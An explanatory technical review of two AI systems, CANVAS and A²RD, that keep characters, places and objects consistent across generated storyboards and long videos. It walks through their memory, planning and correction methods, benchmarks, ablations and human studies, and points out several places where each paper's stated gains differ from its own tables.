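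CANVAS records each object's state and who, if anyone, is carrying it. An object that still exists but is out of the frame counts as "not visible" rather than missing. Ilse's clock would be on the shelf in the first shot, in her hands in the second and with the boy from the third onwards, so the plan for the fourth shot would exclude the clock from the workshop.

The planner also accounts for later shots, which a system can't do if it works only from earlier images. In one of the paper's examples, Santa Claus sits in his workshop writing names in a book, and the next shot is a close-up of him polishing a wooden toy train. With planning, the train is already in the room in the first image, so the close-up looks like a nearer view of the same scene. Without planning, the background has to change abruptly between the two shots.

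The language model makes the plan from the text alone, and the published procedure has no step for revising it once drawing begins. CANVAS protects against drift, but it doesn't stop a cascading failure that began before it received the shot list. If the script calls for "a brass clock" but the shot list includes only "a clock", CANVAS may draw the same plastic alarm clock in every shot.

### Retrieving, drawing and saving

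For each shot, CANVAS chooses which anchor images to retrieve by one of three rules:

- If the shot continues the previous one, it uses the previous image and the characters' anchors. This keeps the layout of the room and the positions of the people.
- If the shot returns to a known place from a different viewpoint, it uses the stored picture of that place and the characters' anchors in the right clothes.
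- If the place is new, it uses the characters' anchors alone.

The detailed algorithm in the appendix adds stored pictures of objects. As a character anchor, it uses the most recent picture of the character if their appearance hasn't changed since the previous shot, and the reference picture for the required look if it has.

An image model, Gemini 3 Pro Image in the tests, then draws several candidates. A multimodal model answers questions about each one and gives it four scores from 1 to 5, one each for how well it fits the shot description and how accurate the characters, background and objects are. CANVAS keeps the candidate with the highest average. It sets no minimum score, so even if every candidate is wrong, the highest-scoring one goes into the storyboard and into memory. Co-Director's refinement loops, by contrast, try again when a score is too low.

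More surprisingly, the prompt for this check leaves out the stored picture of the place. It includes the candidate, the shot description, written descriptions of the planned appearances and object states, the name of the place and, for a continuing shot, the previous image. When the story returns to a museum gallery after a long gap, the checking model therefore receives the label "museum_gallery" but no earlier picture to compare the walls with.

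After choosing an image, the system extracts clean pictures of the people, the place and the objects in it, and stores each under its label. The same character in a blue dress and in a jacket has separate entries, so adding a new costume doesn't overwrite the old one.

The paper is inconsistent about when a new picture of a place replaces the old one. In the main text, this happens only when a planned event changes the place, but in the appendix it happens after every shot. Replacing the picture every time would let small errors build up, as they do when each clip starts from the last frame of the previous one. It could also replace a view of the whole room with a close-up of one corner.

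*GroundShot* (2026), a later system with a similar memory, addresses this risk. Its developers note that a stored background with smeared textures or traces of people can pass those faults on to later shots. Unlike the CANVAS algorithm, their system checks each new background and leaves the memory unchanged if the check fails, which happens most often with close-ups.

### The museum theft, shot by shot

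Mondal and colleagues explain the method with a five-shot story about Ethan, Lena and a golden artefact in a museum. Ethan wears a trench coat throughout. The table shows the memory at each shot. CANVAS also keeps every finished image, in case the next shot continues the scene.

| Shot | What happens | Pictures retrieved | What memory holds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ethan and Lena, in a blue dress, examine the artefact in the gallery | the characters; none of the gallery | Ethan in his coat; Lena in the dress; the gallery with a full display case; the artefact |
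| 2 | The scene in the gallery continues | image 1 and the characters | the same entries, with newer pictures of the characters |
| 3 | In the security room, Lena wears a security jacket | the characters; none of the room | as before, plus Lena in the jacket and the security room |
| 4 | Back in the gallery, a thief takes the artefact | the gallery with a full case; Lena in the jacket | as before, but the gallery's picture now shows an empty case |
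| 5 | Lena is in the gallery in her blue dress again | the gallery with an empty case; Lena in the dress | the same entries, with a newer picture of Lena in the dress |

In the third shot, the system needs a picture of Lena in a jacket that no earlier image shows. The paper allows for one initial reference picture per character, so the image model presumably takes her face from that picture and the jacket from the written plan.

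The fourth shot is the hardest. The image before it shows the security room, so a system that relied on the previous image would have to invent the gallery again. CANVAS has a picture of the gallery, but it shows the artefact still in its case, and in the plan the artefact is gone by this shot. The image model has to reproduce the room but leave out the artefact. If it copies the picture too closely, the artefact remains as a "ghost" object. The candidate check can help here because the checking model's input includes a text description of the artefact's planned state.

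By the fifth shot, the picture matches the plan again. The woman is back in the blue dress, but the case is still empty because the theft is permanent. No single earlier image can serve as a reference, since the blue dress appears only in images with a full case and the empty case appears only in an image with the jacket. The system therefore has to retrieve the room and the woman separately and combine them.

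### How ContinuityEval scores a storyboard

Existing measures mostly compare pictures for overall similarity, so Mondal and colleagues wrote their own test, ContinuityEval. An AI judge compares pairs of images from a storyboard and scores characters, backgrounds and props (movable objects) from 1 to 5.

The judge compares each appearance of a character with that character's next appearance, unless the story calls for a change. It scores the face, the clothing, and the hair and body separately, and the test averages these scores over appearances and then over characters. If the face is hidden in either image, the test leaves out the face score.

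For backgrounds, the judge lists fixed parts of the building, such as walls, doors and pillars. It counts every part that appears, vanishes or moves in a way the camera cannot explain. With N_A parts in one image and N_B in the other, the result is

background consistency = 100 × (1 − violations / max(N_A, N_B))

If a gallery has eight such parts and one of them is a door that appears from nowhere, the result is 87.5 percent, which converts to a mark of 4. A mark of 5 requires at least 90 percent.

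The formula for props is less suited to its purpose. The judge counts the props in each image and the number that match in shape, colour and texture, and then calculates

prop consistency = 100 × matches / min(N_A, N_B)

In the museum example, the image from before the theft shows the case, a sign and the artefact. A correct later image shows the case and the sign, so two out of two objects match and it scores 100. An incorrect later image with the artefact still in place matches three out of three and also scores 100. If the thief had smashed the case, the correct image would score 50, because the broken case would no longer match, while an image that ignored the theft would still score 100. The formula measures whether objects visible in both images look alike, so it doesn't catch objects that appear or vanish without a reason, although the paper describes it as doing so.

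It doesn't check their positions either. *R2M-Bench* measures the objects in a place and their arrangement separately, since a model can reproduce all the furniture and still put it in the wrong positions.

### The three sets of stories

Mondal and colleagues tested CANVAS on two existing benchmarks, ST-Bench and the public ViStoryBench-Lite, which the Co-Director team also used. Because places rarely reappear after a long gap in either one, Mondal and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to write a third set, HardContinuityBench, with frequent returns to earlier places, changes of clothing and close-ups that temporarily hide the room.

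| | ViStoryBench-Lite | ST-Bench | HardContinuityBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 20 | 30 | 5 |
| Average gap before a place returns, in shots | 1.4 | 2.3 | 5.6 |
| Changes in the state of objects, per story | 0.8 | 1.2 | 3.6 |

HardContinuityBench fits the problem best, but it has only five stories, so a one-point gain on a single story would raise the average by 0.2. The paper gives no margins of error. *StoryEngine* (2026), which also tracks a story's state, comes with a larger benchmark of 60 stories with ten shots each. Every story moves between two locations, usually five or six times.

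The strongest competing method in the tests was a simple one that gives Gemini's image model the previous image and a reference picture of the character for every shot. This amounts to always using the first of CANVAS's three retrieval rules, so the comparison shows fairly directly what the plan and the longer memory add, although CANVAS also generates several candidates per shot. Three published systems, AutoStudio, Story-Iter and Story2Board, also ran with the Gemini image model.

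### Scores against the strongest baseline

The table gives the baseline's score and then CANVAS's, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. The percentages follow from the scores.

| Measure | ViStoryBench-Lite | ST-Bench | HardContinuityBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background, consecutive shots | 4.52 → 4.83 (+6.9%) | 4.62 → 4.94 (+6.9%) | 4.48 → 4.88 (+8.9%) |
| Background, returning places | 4.00 → 4.83 (+20.8%) | 3.99 → 4.73 (+18.5%) | 3.83 → 4.88 (+27.4%) |
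| Props | 4.56 → 4.88 (+7.0%) | 4.41 → 4.73 (+7.3%) | 4.06 → 4.19 (+3.2%) |
| Characters | 4.05 → 4.30 (+6.2%) | 3.98 → 4.24 (+6.5%) | 4.39 → 4.91 (+11.8%) |

CANVAS improves most on places the story returns to, as its design suggests it should. The length of the gap seems to matter less than one might expect. The baseline scores 4.00 when the story returns to a place after 1.4 shots on average and 3.83 when it returns after 5.6. The stories differ in other ways too, but a single shot set elsewhere may cause most of the inconsistency. The pattern fits Ma's finding that models lose track of things once they are out of view.

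The paper's text understates the gains for returning places. It reports about 12 percent on the two existing benchmarks and 14.0 percent on HardContinuityBench, but the scores in its table give gains of 18.5 to 27.4 percent. The text also describes gains as larger on HardContinuityBench but leaves out props, which improved by only 3.2 percent there. That is the smallest gain in the table, on the benchmark with the most changes to objects. The prop formula may be partly responsible, since it can penalise a storyboard for showing a change correctly.

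In the abstract, Mondal and colleagues claim improvements of 21.6 percent for backgrounds, 9.6 percent for characters and 7.6 percent for props. These figures don't come from the Gemini scores, whose gains average 22.2, 8.2 and 5.8 percent over the three benchmarks. They lie much closer to a second set of scores with GPT-5 as the judge:

| Measure, judged by GPT-5 | Baseline | CANVAS | Gain | Claim in the abstract |
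|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background, consecutive shots | 4.30 | 4.60 | 7.0% | |
| Background, returning places | 3.80 | 4.60 | 21.1% | 21.6% |
| Characters | 3.82 | 4.18 | 9.4% | 9.6% |
| Props | 4.20 | 4.52 | 7.6% | 7.6% |

The small differences may come from an earlier run. GPT-5 is a sensible judge for the headline results, because a Gemini model might favour images that another Gemini model generated. The abstract doesn't mention that the background figure applies only to places that reappear. The gain from one shot to the next is a third as large.

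CANVAS leads only slightly on ViStoryBench-Lite's own automatic measures. It scored 0.61 for matching the characters' reference pictures, against 0.60 for Story-Iter and 0.58 for the Gemini baseline. It tied with Story-Iter at 0.71 for keeping characters alike from image to image. It followed the shot descriptions about as well as the baseline, 3.60 against 3.61, so the extra constraints did not make it ignore the script. None of these measures tests whether a room stays the same, so the evidence for the main result comes from ContinuityEval and human opinion.

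### What each part contributes

The ablation for backgrounds and props removed one part of CANVAS at a time.

| Version | Background, consecutive shots | Background, returning places | Props |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 4.94 | 4.73 | 4.73 |
| No grouping of shots by place | 2.45 | 3.34 | 4.45 |
| No reuse of stored backgrounds | 2.12 | 2.44 | 4.54 |
| No planning ahead | 4.76 | 4.11 | 3.55 |
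| No updates to the state of props | 4.34 | 4.33 | 3.76 |

According to the text, these tests used 20 stories from several benchmarks, but the full system's scores are identical to its scores on the 30 stories of ST-Bench. If the full system and the reduced versions were tested on different stories, the small differences in the table mean little, though the drops of two points or more are too large for that to explain.

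Without stored backgrounds, CANVAS's score for consecutive shots drops to 2.12, well below the 4.62 of the Gemini baseline on ST-Bench, which has no stored backgrounds either. Switching off the reuse of backgrounds probably also removed the previous image, leaving the model with no picture of the room. If so, the ablation shows only that the model needs such a picture. The comparison with the baseline is a better guide to how much the longer memory helps, and the scores for returning places differ by 0.74.

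Planning ahead matters more for props than tracking their changes does. The prop score falls by 1.18 points without planning and by 0.97 without tracking. An object missing from the first image has to appear suddenly later, and ContinuityEval's judge may then find fewer matches.

Removing the fixed reference picture cut the average score for characters from 4.24 to 2.59. The baseline also has one, so the picture cannot explain CANVAS's lead. Retrieving the right later picture and updating the memory each added about 0.2.

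Mondal and colleagues also removed the question-based selection of candidates. Scores for backgrounds and props fell by only 0.03 to 0.05 on all three benchmarks. For returning places on HardContinuityBench, CANVAS led the baseline by 1.05 points with selection and by 1.00 without it. One possible reason is that the checking prompt lacks a reference picture. Another is that the candidates already start from the same stored background and may differ little. *GroundShot* reports similar results. When its system generated every shot only once, it still beat the strongest rivals on two measures of consistency, and the full system's retries mainly helped in the worst cases.

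Characters are an exception. Without selection among several candidate images, their average score fell by 0.16 on ViStoryBench-Lite, 0.14 on ST-Bench and 0.28 on HardContinuityBench. CANVAS leads the baseline by 0.25, 0.26 and 0.52 on those tests, so selection accounts for more than half of its lead. The paper attributes the gains largely to planning and memory, which is right for places but not for characters. The baseline drew one image per shot, and nobody tested how much of the gap it would close with three, the number at which CANVAS's own scores stopped improving.

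### What people preferred

For the human study, Mondal and colleagues took 60 scenes from 20 stories and paired CANVAS's version of each with the versions from four rival systems, making 240 pairs. Fifteen people saw the full storyboards and compared the selected scenes for backgrounds, props, characters and overall quality, with ties allowed. They were told that a removed or stolen object should not reappear, a case the prop formula misses.

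Raters preferred CANVAS overall to AutoStudio in 52 of 60 scenes (86.7 percent), and to the strongest baseline, a simpler method, in 41 of 60 (68.3 percent). If the 60 comparisons with the strongest baseline were independent, the true preference rate would probably lie between about 56 and 79 percent. Scenes from the same story tend to succeed or fail together, so the real uncertainty is wider. CANVAS still appears to be better, but people would choose the strongest baseline or call a tie in roughly one case out of three.

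All fifteen raters belonged to the authors' research group. They did not know which system had made each storyboard, and the order was random, which removes the most obvious source of bias. They may still have recognised the typical look of a system they had seen in development, and people who study continuity errors professionally probably notice more of them than ordinary viewers do.

### From still images to video

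CANVAS's lead was larger in the video test, which used Veo 3.1 to turn storyboards into 1.5-minute videos, than in most of the image tests. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, its videos averaged 4.03 out of 5 over eight measures, against 3.33 for the Gemini baseline. CANVAS scored 4.00 on both character consistency and narrative coherence, and the baseline scored 2.20 on both. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, CANVAS had a smaller lead in narrative coherence, at 3.00 against 2.25, but still a large one in character consistency, at 4.00 against 2.50.

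The paper doesn't report how many videos the judges watched. Nearly all of the first judge's scores are multiples of 0.2 and all of the second's are multiples of 0.25, as they would be if whole-number marks were averaged over five videos for the first judge and four for the second. If the judges did watch so few, the results are encouraging but come from a very small sample.

CANVAS scored 3.80 for how well its videos obeyed physical laws, the same as the baseline and below Story-Iter's 4.40. It supplied only the first frame of each clip, so how people and objects moved after that depended on Veo alone. Mondal and colleagues acknowledge that CANVAS does not fully model physical interactions or complex motion. They also warn that generating several candidates per shot takes a lot of computation, that HardContinuityBench is small, and that the planner may not reliably identify characters, places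 and objects in ambiguous or abstract stories. The project page lists the code as "coming soon".

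## A²RD: generating and correcting a video clip by clip

CANVAS works only with still images, so it can't correct a clip in which a face changes or a table suddenly appears. A²RD (Agentic Auto-Regressive Diffusion), by Do and colleagues, checks the clips as well. "Autoregressive" means that each new part depends on the parts before it, so a mistake in one clip can spread to later ones. A²RD makes this less likely by correcting each clip before starting the next.

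The system works from a storyline that describes each clip in a sentence or so. The user can supply the storyline, or a language model can write it from a shorter request. Each clip then goes through a cycle of four steps:

- Retrieve: find the earlier pictures, notes and clips that matter for the new clip.
- Synthesize: generate the still images at the clip's boundaries, then the clip itself.
- Refine: score the result, and edit or regenerate it if it falls short.
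- Update: store the accepted clip and a description of what it shows.

The middle two steps happen once for the stills and once for the clip. In the main tests, Gemini 3 Flash handled language and checking, Nano Banana 2 generated the stills, and Veo 3.1 generated the clips.

Do and colleagues describe A²RD as the first system of its type to combine a memory, a choice of generation modes and self-correction. The combination may be new, but *CoAgent* (2025) had already described two of the three parts, with a memory for characters and objects and a checking step that regenerates only the shots that need it.

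### The reference images and the memory

Before making the first clip, the language model reads the whole storyline and lists the main characters, objects and places. It also works out what each place must contain for later scenes, as CANVAS does when it puts the toy train in Santa's workshop before anyone polishes it. The image model then draws a reference image for each entry. If one entry depends on another, such as a clock that belongs in a particular workshop, the image model draws the workshop first and uses that picture when it draws the clock.

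Descriptions of places are detailed at this stage because most of a room stays the same throughout a story. Character descriptions are brief because clothes and physical condition may change. The system adds those details later, when it writes the prompt for each frame.

For each finished clip, the memory stores a text description, the first and last frames, and the clip itself. The text describes what each person, object and place looks like, how they change and move, where they are in relation to one another, and what the camera does. The frames preserve details that words can't capture, and the system needs the clip to compare movement where two clips join.

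The language model writes the text record after examining the finished clip, whereas CANVAS plans everything from the script. If the video model gives Ilse a scarf that nobody asked for and the check misses it, A²RD records the scarf, so later clips can include it too. This keeps the film consistent but makes the mistake part of the story.

One of the paper's examples shows why the system needs text records as well as pictures. A marathon runner called Elena wears the number 402, which is out of view for about nine scenes. Her torso is visible again in scene 38. Without the text records, the prompt for the new frame didn't mention the number, and the image model left it out. With them, the system added the number to the prompt and it reappeared on her shirt.

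### Extrapolation and interpolation

A²RD can generate a clip in two ways. In extrapolation, the video model receives only the first frame and continues from there. Last-frame chaining extrapolates every clip. In interpolation, the model receives the first and last frames and fills in what happens between them.

Extrapolation fails when something important lies outside the first frame. If a clip opens on Ilse's hands winding the clock and the camera then pulls back, the video model may put the window on the wrong wall.

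Interpolation would prevent this, because the last frame could show the window in the right place. But the image model has to draw that frame before the clip exists. If Ilse is walking across the town square, the model must work out what she and the camera will be passing eight seconds later, using only still pictures of the square. It may draw her beside the same fountain again, and the finished clip will show her walking without getting anywhere. Do and colleagues found this problem with a woman walking down a Tokyo street, where the surroundings should change as she goes.

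The language model chooses the mode for each clip by the following rule:

- Extrapolate if the clip stays in one setting and the next clip continues directly from it.
- Interpolate otherwise, for example if the next clip jumps to another known place.

Ilse's first clip would use interpolation because the story moves from the workshop to the square. If her walk across the square took two clips, the system would extrapolate the first. The language model's choices matched those of human experts more than 85 percent of the time, and in most of its errors it interpolated when it should have extrapolated.

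The last frame of one clip is also the first frame of the next, so when the story changes location, the change has to happen within a clip. Ilse's first clip would begin in the workshop and end on a picture of the square, and the video model would have to connect them with a cut or some other transition.

A story can also return to an action it left several clips earlier. In one example, scene 6 contains three short shots, of a red sports car, a dog and a steam train, and scene 12 returns to the car. The stored first and last frames of scene 6 don't show the car at the moment the story left it, so A²RD extracts the final frame of each shot from the stored clip and starts scene 12 from the frame that shows the car.

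### Correcting the boundary frames

The system starts with the stills because a bad one would spoil the clips on both sides of it. Gemini scores each candidate from 1 to 10 on eight measures. Some compare the picture with those retrieved from memory. These include earlier views of the same place, which CANVAS leaves out of its check. Others compare a written description of the new picture with the earlier text records. The last two cover how well the picture follows its prompt and whether it is physically plausible.

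The spatial logic measure catches errors that comparing individual objects would miss. In one example, a white car stood in a driveway facing the road, and a later frame showed the same car facing the other way. The car, the house and the people all matched, so the frame passed every other test. If the system had used that frame, the video model would have needed to turn the car round during the clip.

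Another measure is whether the story has advanced since the previous frame. Without it, the loop could reward frames that barely differ, since near-copies are almost perfectly consistent.

If a frame needs work, the language model decides whether to edit it or regenerate it. The system edits frames with small errors, such as a missing tool on a table, fixing only one problem per edit because image models struggle to correct several at once. For larger errors, such as a wrong layout or an impossible camera angle, it rewrites the prompt and regenerates the frame. It stops early if the average score reaches 9. Otherwise it runs all its rounds and keeps the best candidate, even if it still has a visible fault.

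### Correcting the clips

The system scores each clip on ten measures. It checks that people and places stay the same within the clip. If the clip directly continues an earlier one, the system also compares the two clips' appearance, movement and camera work. For an interpolated clip, it checks whether the action leads naturally to the last frame.

How the system corrects a clip depends on the mode. An interpolated clip already has a checked frame at each end, so the system only rewrites the prompt and regenerates the clip.

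An extrapolated clip has no planned last frame, and a better prompt may not be enough to fix a face that appears halfway through. The system therefore takes the clip's last frame, edits it to correct the errors, and regenerates the clip by interpolating between the first frame and the corrected one. Extrapolation is good at developing the action and surroundings in the first attempt, while interpolation is good at restoring details from the corrected frame. In a story about a carpenter, this restored a missing blue scarf in one clip and, in the next, corrected the face of a man who looked very like the carpenter but was someone else.

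The instructions for rewriting clip prompts, which Do and colleagues print in an appendix, also call for a still camera unless the scene explicitly requires it to zoom, pan or move. A still camera brings less new material into view, so the video model has less to invent. This probably helps consistency, but it may also make the film look too static.

The loop never returns to an earlier clip. For example, the fifth clip might give the workshop a second door that the check misses. If a later check detects that the room no longer matches its reference image, the system can remove the door from the new clip but not from the fifth.

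### A memory for prompts

When A²RD rewrites a prompt, it looks up similar cases from earlier corrections. Each case contains the original prompt, the rewritten version, the scores and a label. The label is "success" if every score improved and "failure" if every score got worse. The language model compares successes with failures, lists the lessons and applies the relevant ones to the new prompt.

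The lessons are mostly practical. One is to replace phrases such as "identical to Scene 5" with physical facts, such as a sink that stands to the left of a stone oven. Another is to describe an action by touch or mechanism, for example by writing that a character squeezes a trigger instead of pressing a nozzle.

The labelling rule is so strict that a good rewrite may not count as a success, because many scores start above 9 and a score of 10 cannot improve. Do and colleagues start the memory with a few cases prepared in advance, but they don't say how many it held during the tests or what happens to mixed results.

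The main example is a frame of a baker wiping down a workbench. The system retrieved ten successes and five failures, drew twelve lessons from them and rewrote the prompt, and the average score rose from 6.4 to 8.3. The rewrite also changed a white shirt dusted with flour to a black shirt, and light growing warmer at sunrise to cool blue light. The new picture scored 10 for matching the reference images of the characters, so the black shirt may be a correction, but a user who had asked for a white shirt would still want to know about the change.

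### The parallel version

The full system finishes each clip before starting the next. Do and colleagues also built a faster version, A²RD-Par, which makes and corrects all the boundary frames in order and then generates all the clips in parallel.

If a video has N clips, each needing k rounds of generation that take time L, video generation takes

N × k × L

in the full system and L in the parallel one, given enough hardware. For 40 clips with two rounds each, this means 80 periods of waiting in one case and one in the other. The stills still have to follow one another, so the whole process doesn't speed up by that much.

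The parallel version can no longer extrapolate, because every clip needs a last frame in advance. It also no longer checks or corrects the finished clips.

### LVBench-C

Existing tests rarely checked whether something would look right after a long absence, so Do and colleagues created their own, LVBench-C. Its stories last 3, 5 or 10 minutes and have 24, 40 or about 80 scenes, each one an eight-second clip. The main characters, objects or places disappear for at least ten clips (80 seconds) and then return, sometimes in a different condition.

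In a three-minute story, a chef browns beef in a cast-iron pot, spends ten scenes preparing vegetables and laying the table, and returns to find the pot full of stew. In a five-minute story, two men in torn undershirts disappear for ten scenes, then reappear at a casino in badly fitting tuxedos. A ten-minute story follows a storm at a lighthouse and moves between the lantern room, the staircase and the base of the tower, all of which are damaged during the story.

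The paper gives two different sizes for the benchmark. The text states that there are 120 stories, and the table lists 125. Both include 50 stories of three minutes and 50 of five minutes, so the difference must come from the ten-minute set. The text first gives that set 25 stories but then breaks it down into 10 about characters, 5 about objects and 5 about places, which makes 20. The table also lists 5,200 scene descriptions, and this matches the larger figure:

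50 × 24 + 50 × 40 + 25 × 80 = 5,200

With 20 ten-minute stories, the total would be 4,800, so the benchmark probably has 125 stories, five of which are missing from the breakdown. The tests used only 50 stories: 20 lasting three minutes, 20 lasting five minutes and 10 lasting ten minutes.

A Gemini model wrote the stories and revised them for logic and realism. A Claude model then checked them again, and the researchers reviewed some by hand. When something reappears, the stories usually state how it has changed. The casino scene, for instance, mentions the tuxedos, so a system doesn't have to infer the new clothes from earlier events. It is harder to preserve details the text doesn't mention, such as the men's faces.

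### Results at one, three and five minutes

The 40 prompts for the one-minute videos come from VBench-Long, an existing benchmark. Besides last-frame chaining, MovieAgent and VideoMemory, the competing systems included ViMax, a team of agents that plans the story and tries to keep its look consistent (*ViMax*, 2026). For each measure, the table gives the best competing score, followed by the full A²RD system's score. The percentages are calculated from unrounded scores.

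| Measure | 1 minute | 3 minutes | 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative coherence | 0.75 → 0.90 (+20%) | 0.86 → 0.90 (+5%) | 0.83 → 0.95 (+15%) |
| Character consistency | 0.57 → 0.74 (+28%) | 0.37 → 0.43 (+16%) | 0.38 → 0.44 (+16%) |
| Consistency of places | 0.73 → 0.84 (+15%) | 0.36 → 0.41 (+17%) | 0.40 → 0.41 (+4%) |

A²RD leads in every cell. In the abstract, Do and colleagues claim gains of up to 30 percent in consistency and 20 percent in narrative coherence across videos of one to ten minutes, but both figures come from the one-minute test. The 30 percent is rounded and refers to character consistency, where A²RD led VideoMemory by 28 percent and ViMax by 32 percent. Each one-minute video shows a single continuous scene, so these gains come from the test that requires the least long-term memory.

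The parallel version scored higher than the full system for keeping places consistent in the longer videos, with 0.43 against 0.41 at three minutes and 0.46 against 0.41 at five, even though Do and colleagues warn that it gives up some spatial consistency. One likely reason is that it always interpolates, which keeps backgrounds closer to the stored pictures. Its narrative scores of 0.81, 0.86 and 0.88 were lower than the full system's at every length.

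The measure of smooth movement between clips is of little use for judging any of the systems. A²RD scored 0.994 at one minute, which Do and colleagues call a substantial lead, but last-frame chaining scored 0.990. At three minutes, unlinked clips scored 0.986 and chained clips scored 0.979, although a measure of how smoothly clips join should not favour unlinked ones.

### Whether the scores are comparable across lengths

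Character consistency fell from 0.74 at one minute to 0.44 at five, but this doesn't mean that A²RD got 44 percent of the characters right. To compute the score, software cuts the characters out of the keyframes and turns each cut-out into a long list of numbers, a vector, that represents its appearance. For two vectors *a* and *b*, the similarity is

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

which is 1 if they point in the same direction. The final score averages this over pairs of scenes in which the character should look the same.

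The same woman can score low if one picture shows her face in sunlight and another shows her in profile at night. A continuous one-minute scene contains fewer such differences than a five-minute story set in several places. Running the measure on films with real actors could show how high a perfect system would score, but the paper includes no such test.

Clips generated with no link between them give a rough lower reference point. They scored 0.27 for characters at one minute and 0.31 at five, so the longer test isn't simply a harsher version of the shorter one. A²RD scored 0.47 above this level at one minute and 0.13 above it at five, while the best rival scored 0.30 and 0.07 above it. A²RD's advantage over the best rival is about 54 percent at one minute and 89 percent at five when measured from this level, but 28 and 16 percent by the usual calculation, which measures from zero. The percentages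 depend heavily on where the scale starts, and this scale has no natural starting point.

Narrative coherence isn't comparable across the tests either. A²RD scored higher at five minutes than at one, though a longer story is surely harder to tell. Gemini 3 Pro produced the scores by comparing each video with a story, and the type of story differed between tests. Comparing systems within one column of the table is therefore safer than comparing one system's scores across a row. Even within a column, each score for the longer videos is an average over only 20 videos, and the paper gives no margins of error.

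### More attempts or better corrections

A²RD can generate up to six versions of a clip, while competing systems make one, so part of its lead could come from having more to choose from. To test this, Do and colleagues gave two of the competing systems the same number of attempts on the one-minute videos and used Gemini 3 Pro to pick the best. Consistency here is the average over characters and places.

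| System | Consistency, one attempt | Consistency, with selection or correction |
|---|---|---|
| Last-frame chaining | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| VideoMemory | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| A²RD | 0.73 | 0.78 |

All three gained about the same amount. Even without its correction loops, A²RD was more consistent than VideoMemory after selection, so its lead in consistency comes mainly from its memory and how it makes frames.

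The corrections matter much more for narrative coherence. They raised A²RD's score from 0.74 to 0.90, while last-frame chaining's score fell with more attempts. Without the corrections, A²RD scored no better than chaining did with a single attempt.

The systems had equal numbers of attempts in the comparison, but their clips were selected by different criteria. The judge assessed the rivals' clips only on how well they matched the prompt, picture quality and how natural the movement looked. A²RD also checked whether the story was progressing. Do and colleagues credit these broader checks with much of the gain, which is plausible, but they did not use the same checks to select among the rivals' clips, so it is hard to know how much the cycle of correction adds beyond the benefit of better criteria.

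### What each part contributes

The ablations also used the one-minute videos.

| Version | Narrative | Characters | Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| No memory | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| No text records | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| No stored clips | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| No reference images | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| No correction loops | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Simpler prompt rewriting | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
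| Always extrapolate | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Always interpolate | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.85 |

Removing the memory hurts the results most, but it also disables the correction loops, which need earlier material for comparison. The text records matter more than the stored clips.

The results for the two versions with a fixed mode support choosing between modes. Of the versions in the table, the one that always interpolates had the most consistent characters and places but the weakest narrative. The woman and the Tokyo street look the same throughout.

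The prompt memory accounts for about two thirds of the correction loops' total gain in narrative score. With a simpler method of rewriting prompts, the loops raised the score only from 0.74 to 0.79. This effect is surprisingly large for a database with such a strict rule for labelling cases, and a second run would show how much of it was chance.

In Do and colleagues' table, removing the reference images lowered the narrative score by about 0.09 and the score for places by about 0.04, although they write that the removal has little effect on the narrative and mainly hurts places.

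The paper also reports that, during correction, the checking model's score for spatial logic in frames rose from 7.1 to 8.7 out of 10, and its score for the match between places in clips rose from 7.4 to 8.8. These gains are weaker evidence than the ablations, because the system used the same scores to choose which versions to keep.

A²RD also worked with two open video models, LTX-Video and Wan 2.2. Compared with last-frame chaining, it raised character consistency from 0.50 to 0.70 with LTX-Video and from 0.51 to 0.69 with Wan. Wan can't interpolate, so A²RD had to extrapolate every clip. It still scored 0.80 for narrative, against 0.67 for chaining. The method therefore doesn't depend on Veo, though these tests also used one-minute videos.

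### What people thought of the one-minute videos

Seven people rated the videos made from the 40 one-minute prompts on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing which system had made each one.

| Measure | A²RD | Parallel version | VideoMemory | Last-frame chaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 4.89 | 4.74 | 4.40 | 3.95 |
| Objects | 4.67 | 4.26 | 4.05 | 4.05 |
| Places | 4.52 | 4.17 | 3.95 | 3.85 |
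| Smooth transitions | 4.34 | 3.71 | 3.10 | 3.63 |
| Narrative | 4.75 | 4.17 | 3.65 | 4.11 |
| Match with reference images | 4.91 | 4.71 | 4.40 | not rated |
| Average | 4.68 | 4.29 | 3.93 | 3.92 |

A²RD scored highest on every measure, and a lead of 0.75 points on a five-point scale is large enough for ordinary viewers to notice. Raters preferred the full system to the parallel version in every respect, most clearly for smooth transitions, so correcting the finished clips seems worthwhile when time allows.

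VideoMemory was the best rival only because its average includes a score for matching reference images, which doesn't apply to last-frame chaining. On the five measures they share, chaining averaged 3.92 and VideoMemory 3.83. The paper also gives the best rival score for smooth transitions as 3.34, but the table lists 3.63 for chaining. A²RD scores higher in both comparisons.

At least two people rated each sample. Do and colleagues did not report how well the raters agreed because, they explain, several videos had only two raters and a measure of agreement would mean little. Raters were told to expect about 30 minutes of work, but two ratings for each of the 280 videos would have required at least 80 minutes of viewing per person. The raters therefore either worked much longer than 30 minutes or did not rate every video twice. They saw none of the three-, five- or ten-minute videos, so the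 evidence for those lengths comes entirely from automatic scores.

### Ten minutes, and the errors that remain

For longer videos, Do and colleagues added a simpler test. A multimodal model compared each clip's opening frame with earlier frames and reference images, and marked the frame wrong only if it had an obvious error that the story didn't explain. The scores are the percentage of clips without such an error.

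| | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | 96.7% | 90.5% |
| Objects | 95.0% | 91.5% |
| Places | 91.8% | 84.0% |

At 84 percent, about 13 of the 80 clips in a ten-minute video open in a place that is clearly wrong. An obvious error in a character appears in 9.5 percent, or seven or eight clips, though some of these may be the same clips. A viewer would probably notice several of these errors, so the videos would need repairs before anyone could use them as finished films.

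The error rate also rises with length, nearly doubling for places and nearly tripling for characters. Having more clips would not raise the rate if each clip had the same chance of an error. Errors may build up over time, or the ten-minute stories may be harder. It's unclear from the results which explanation is right, because only ten of these stories were tested and no rival system was tested at that length.

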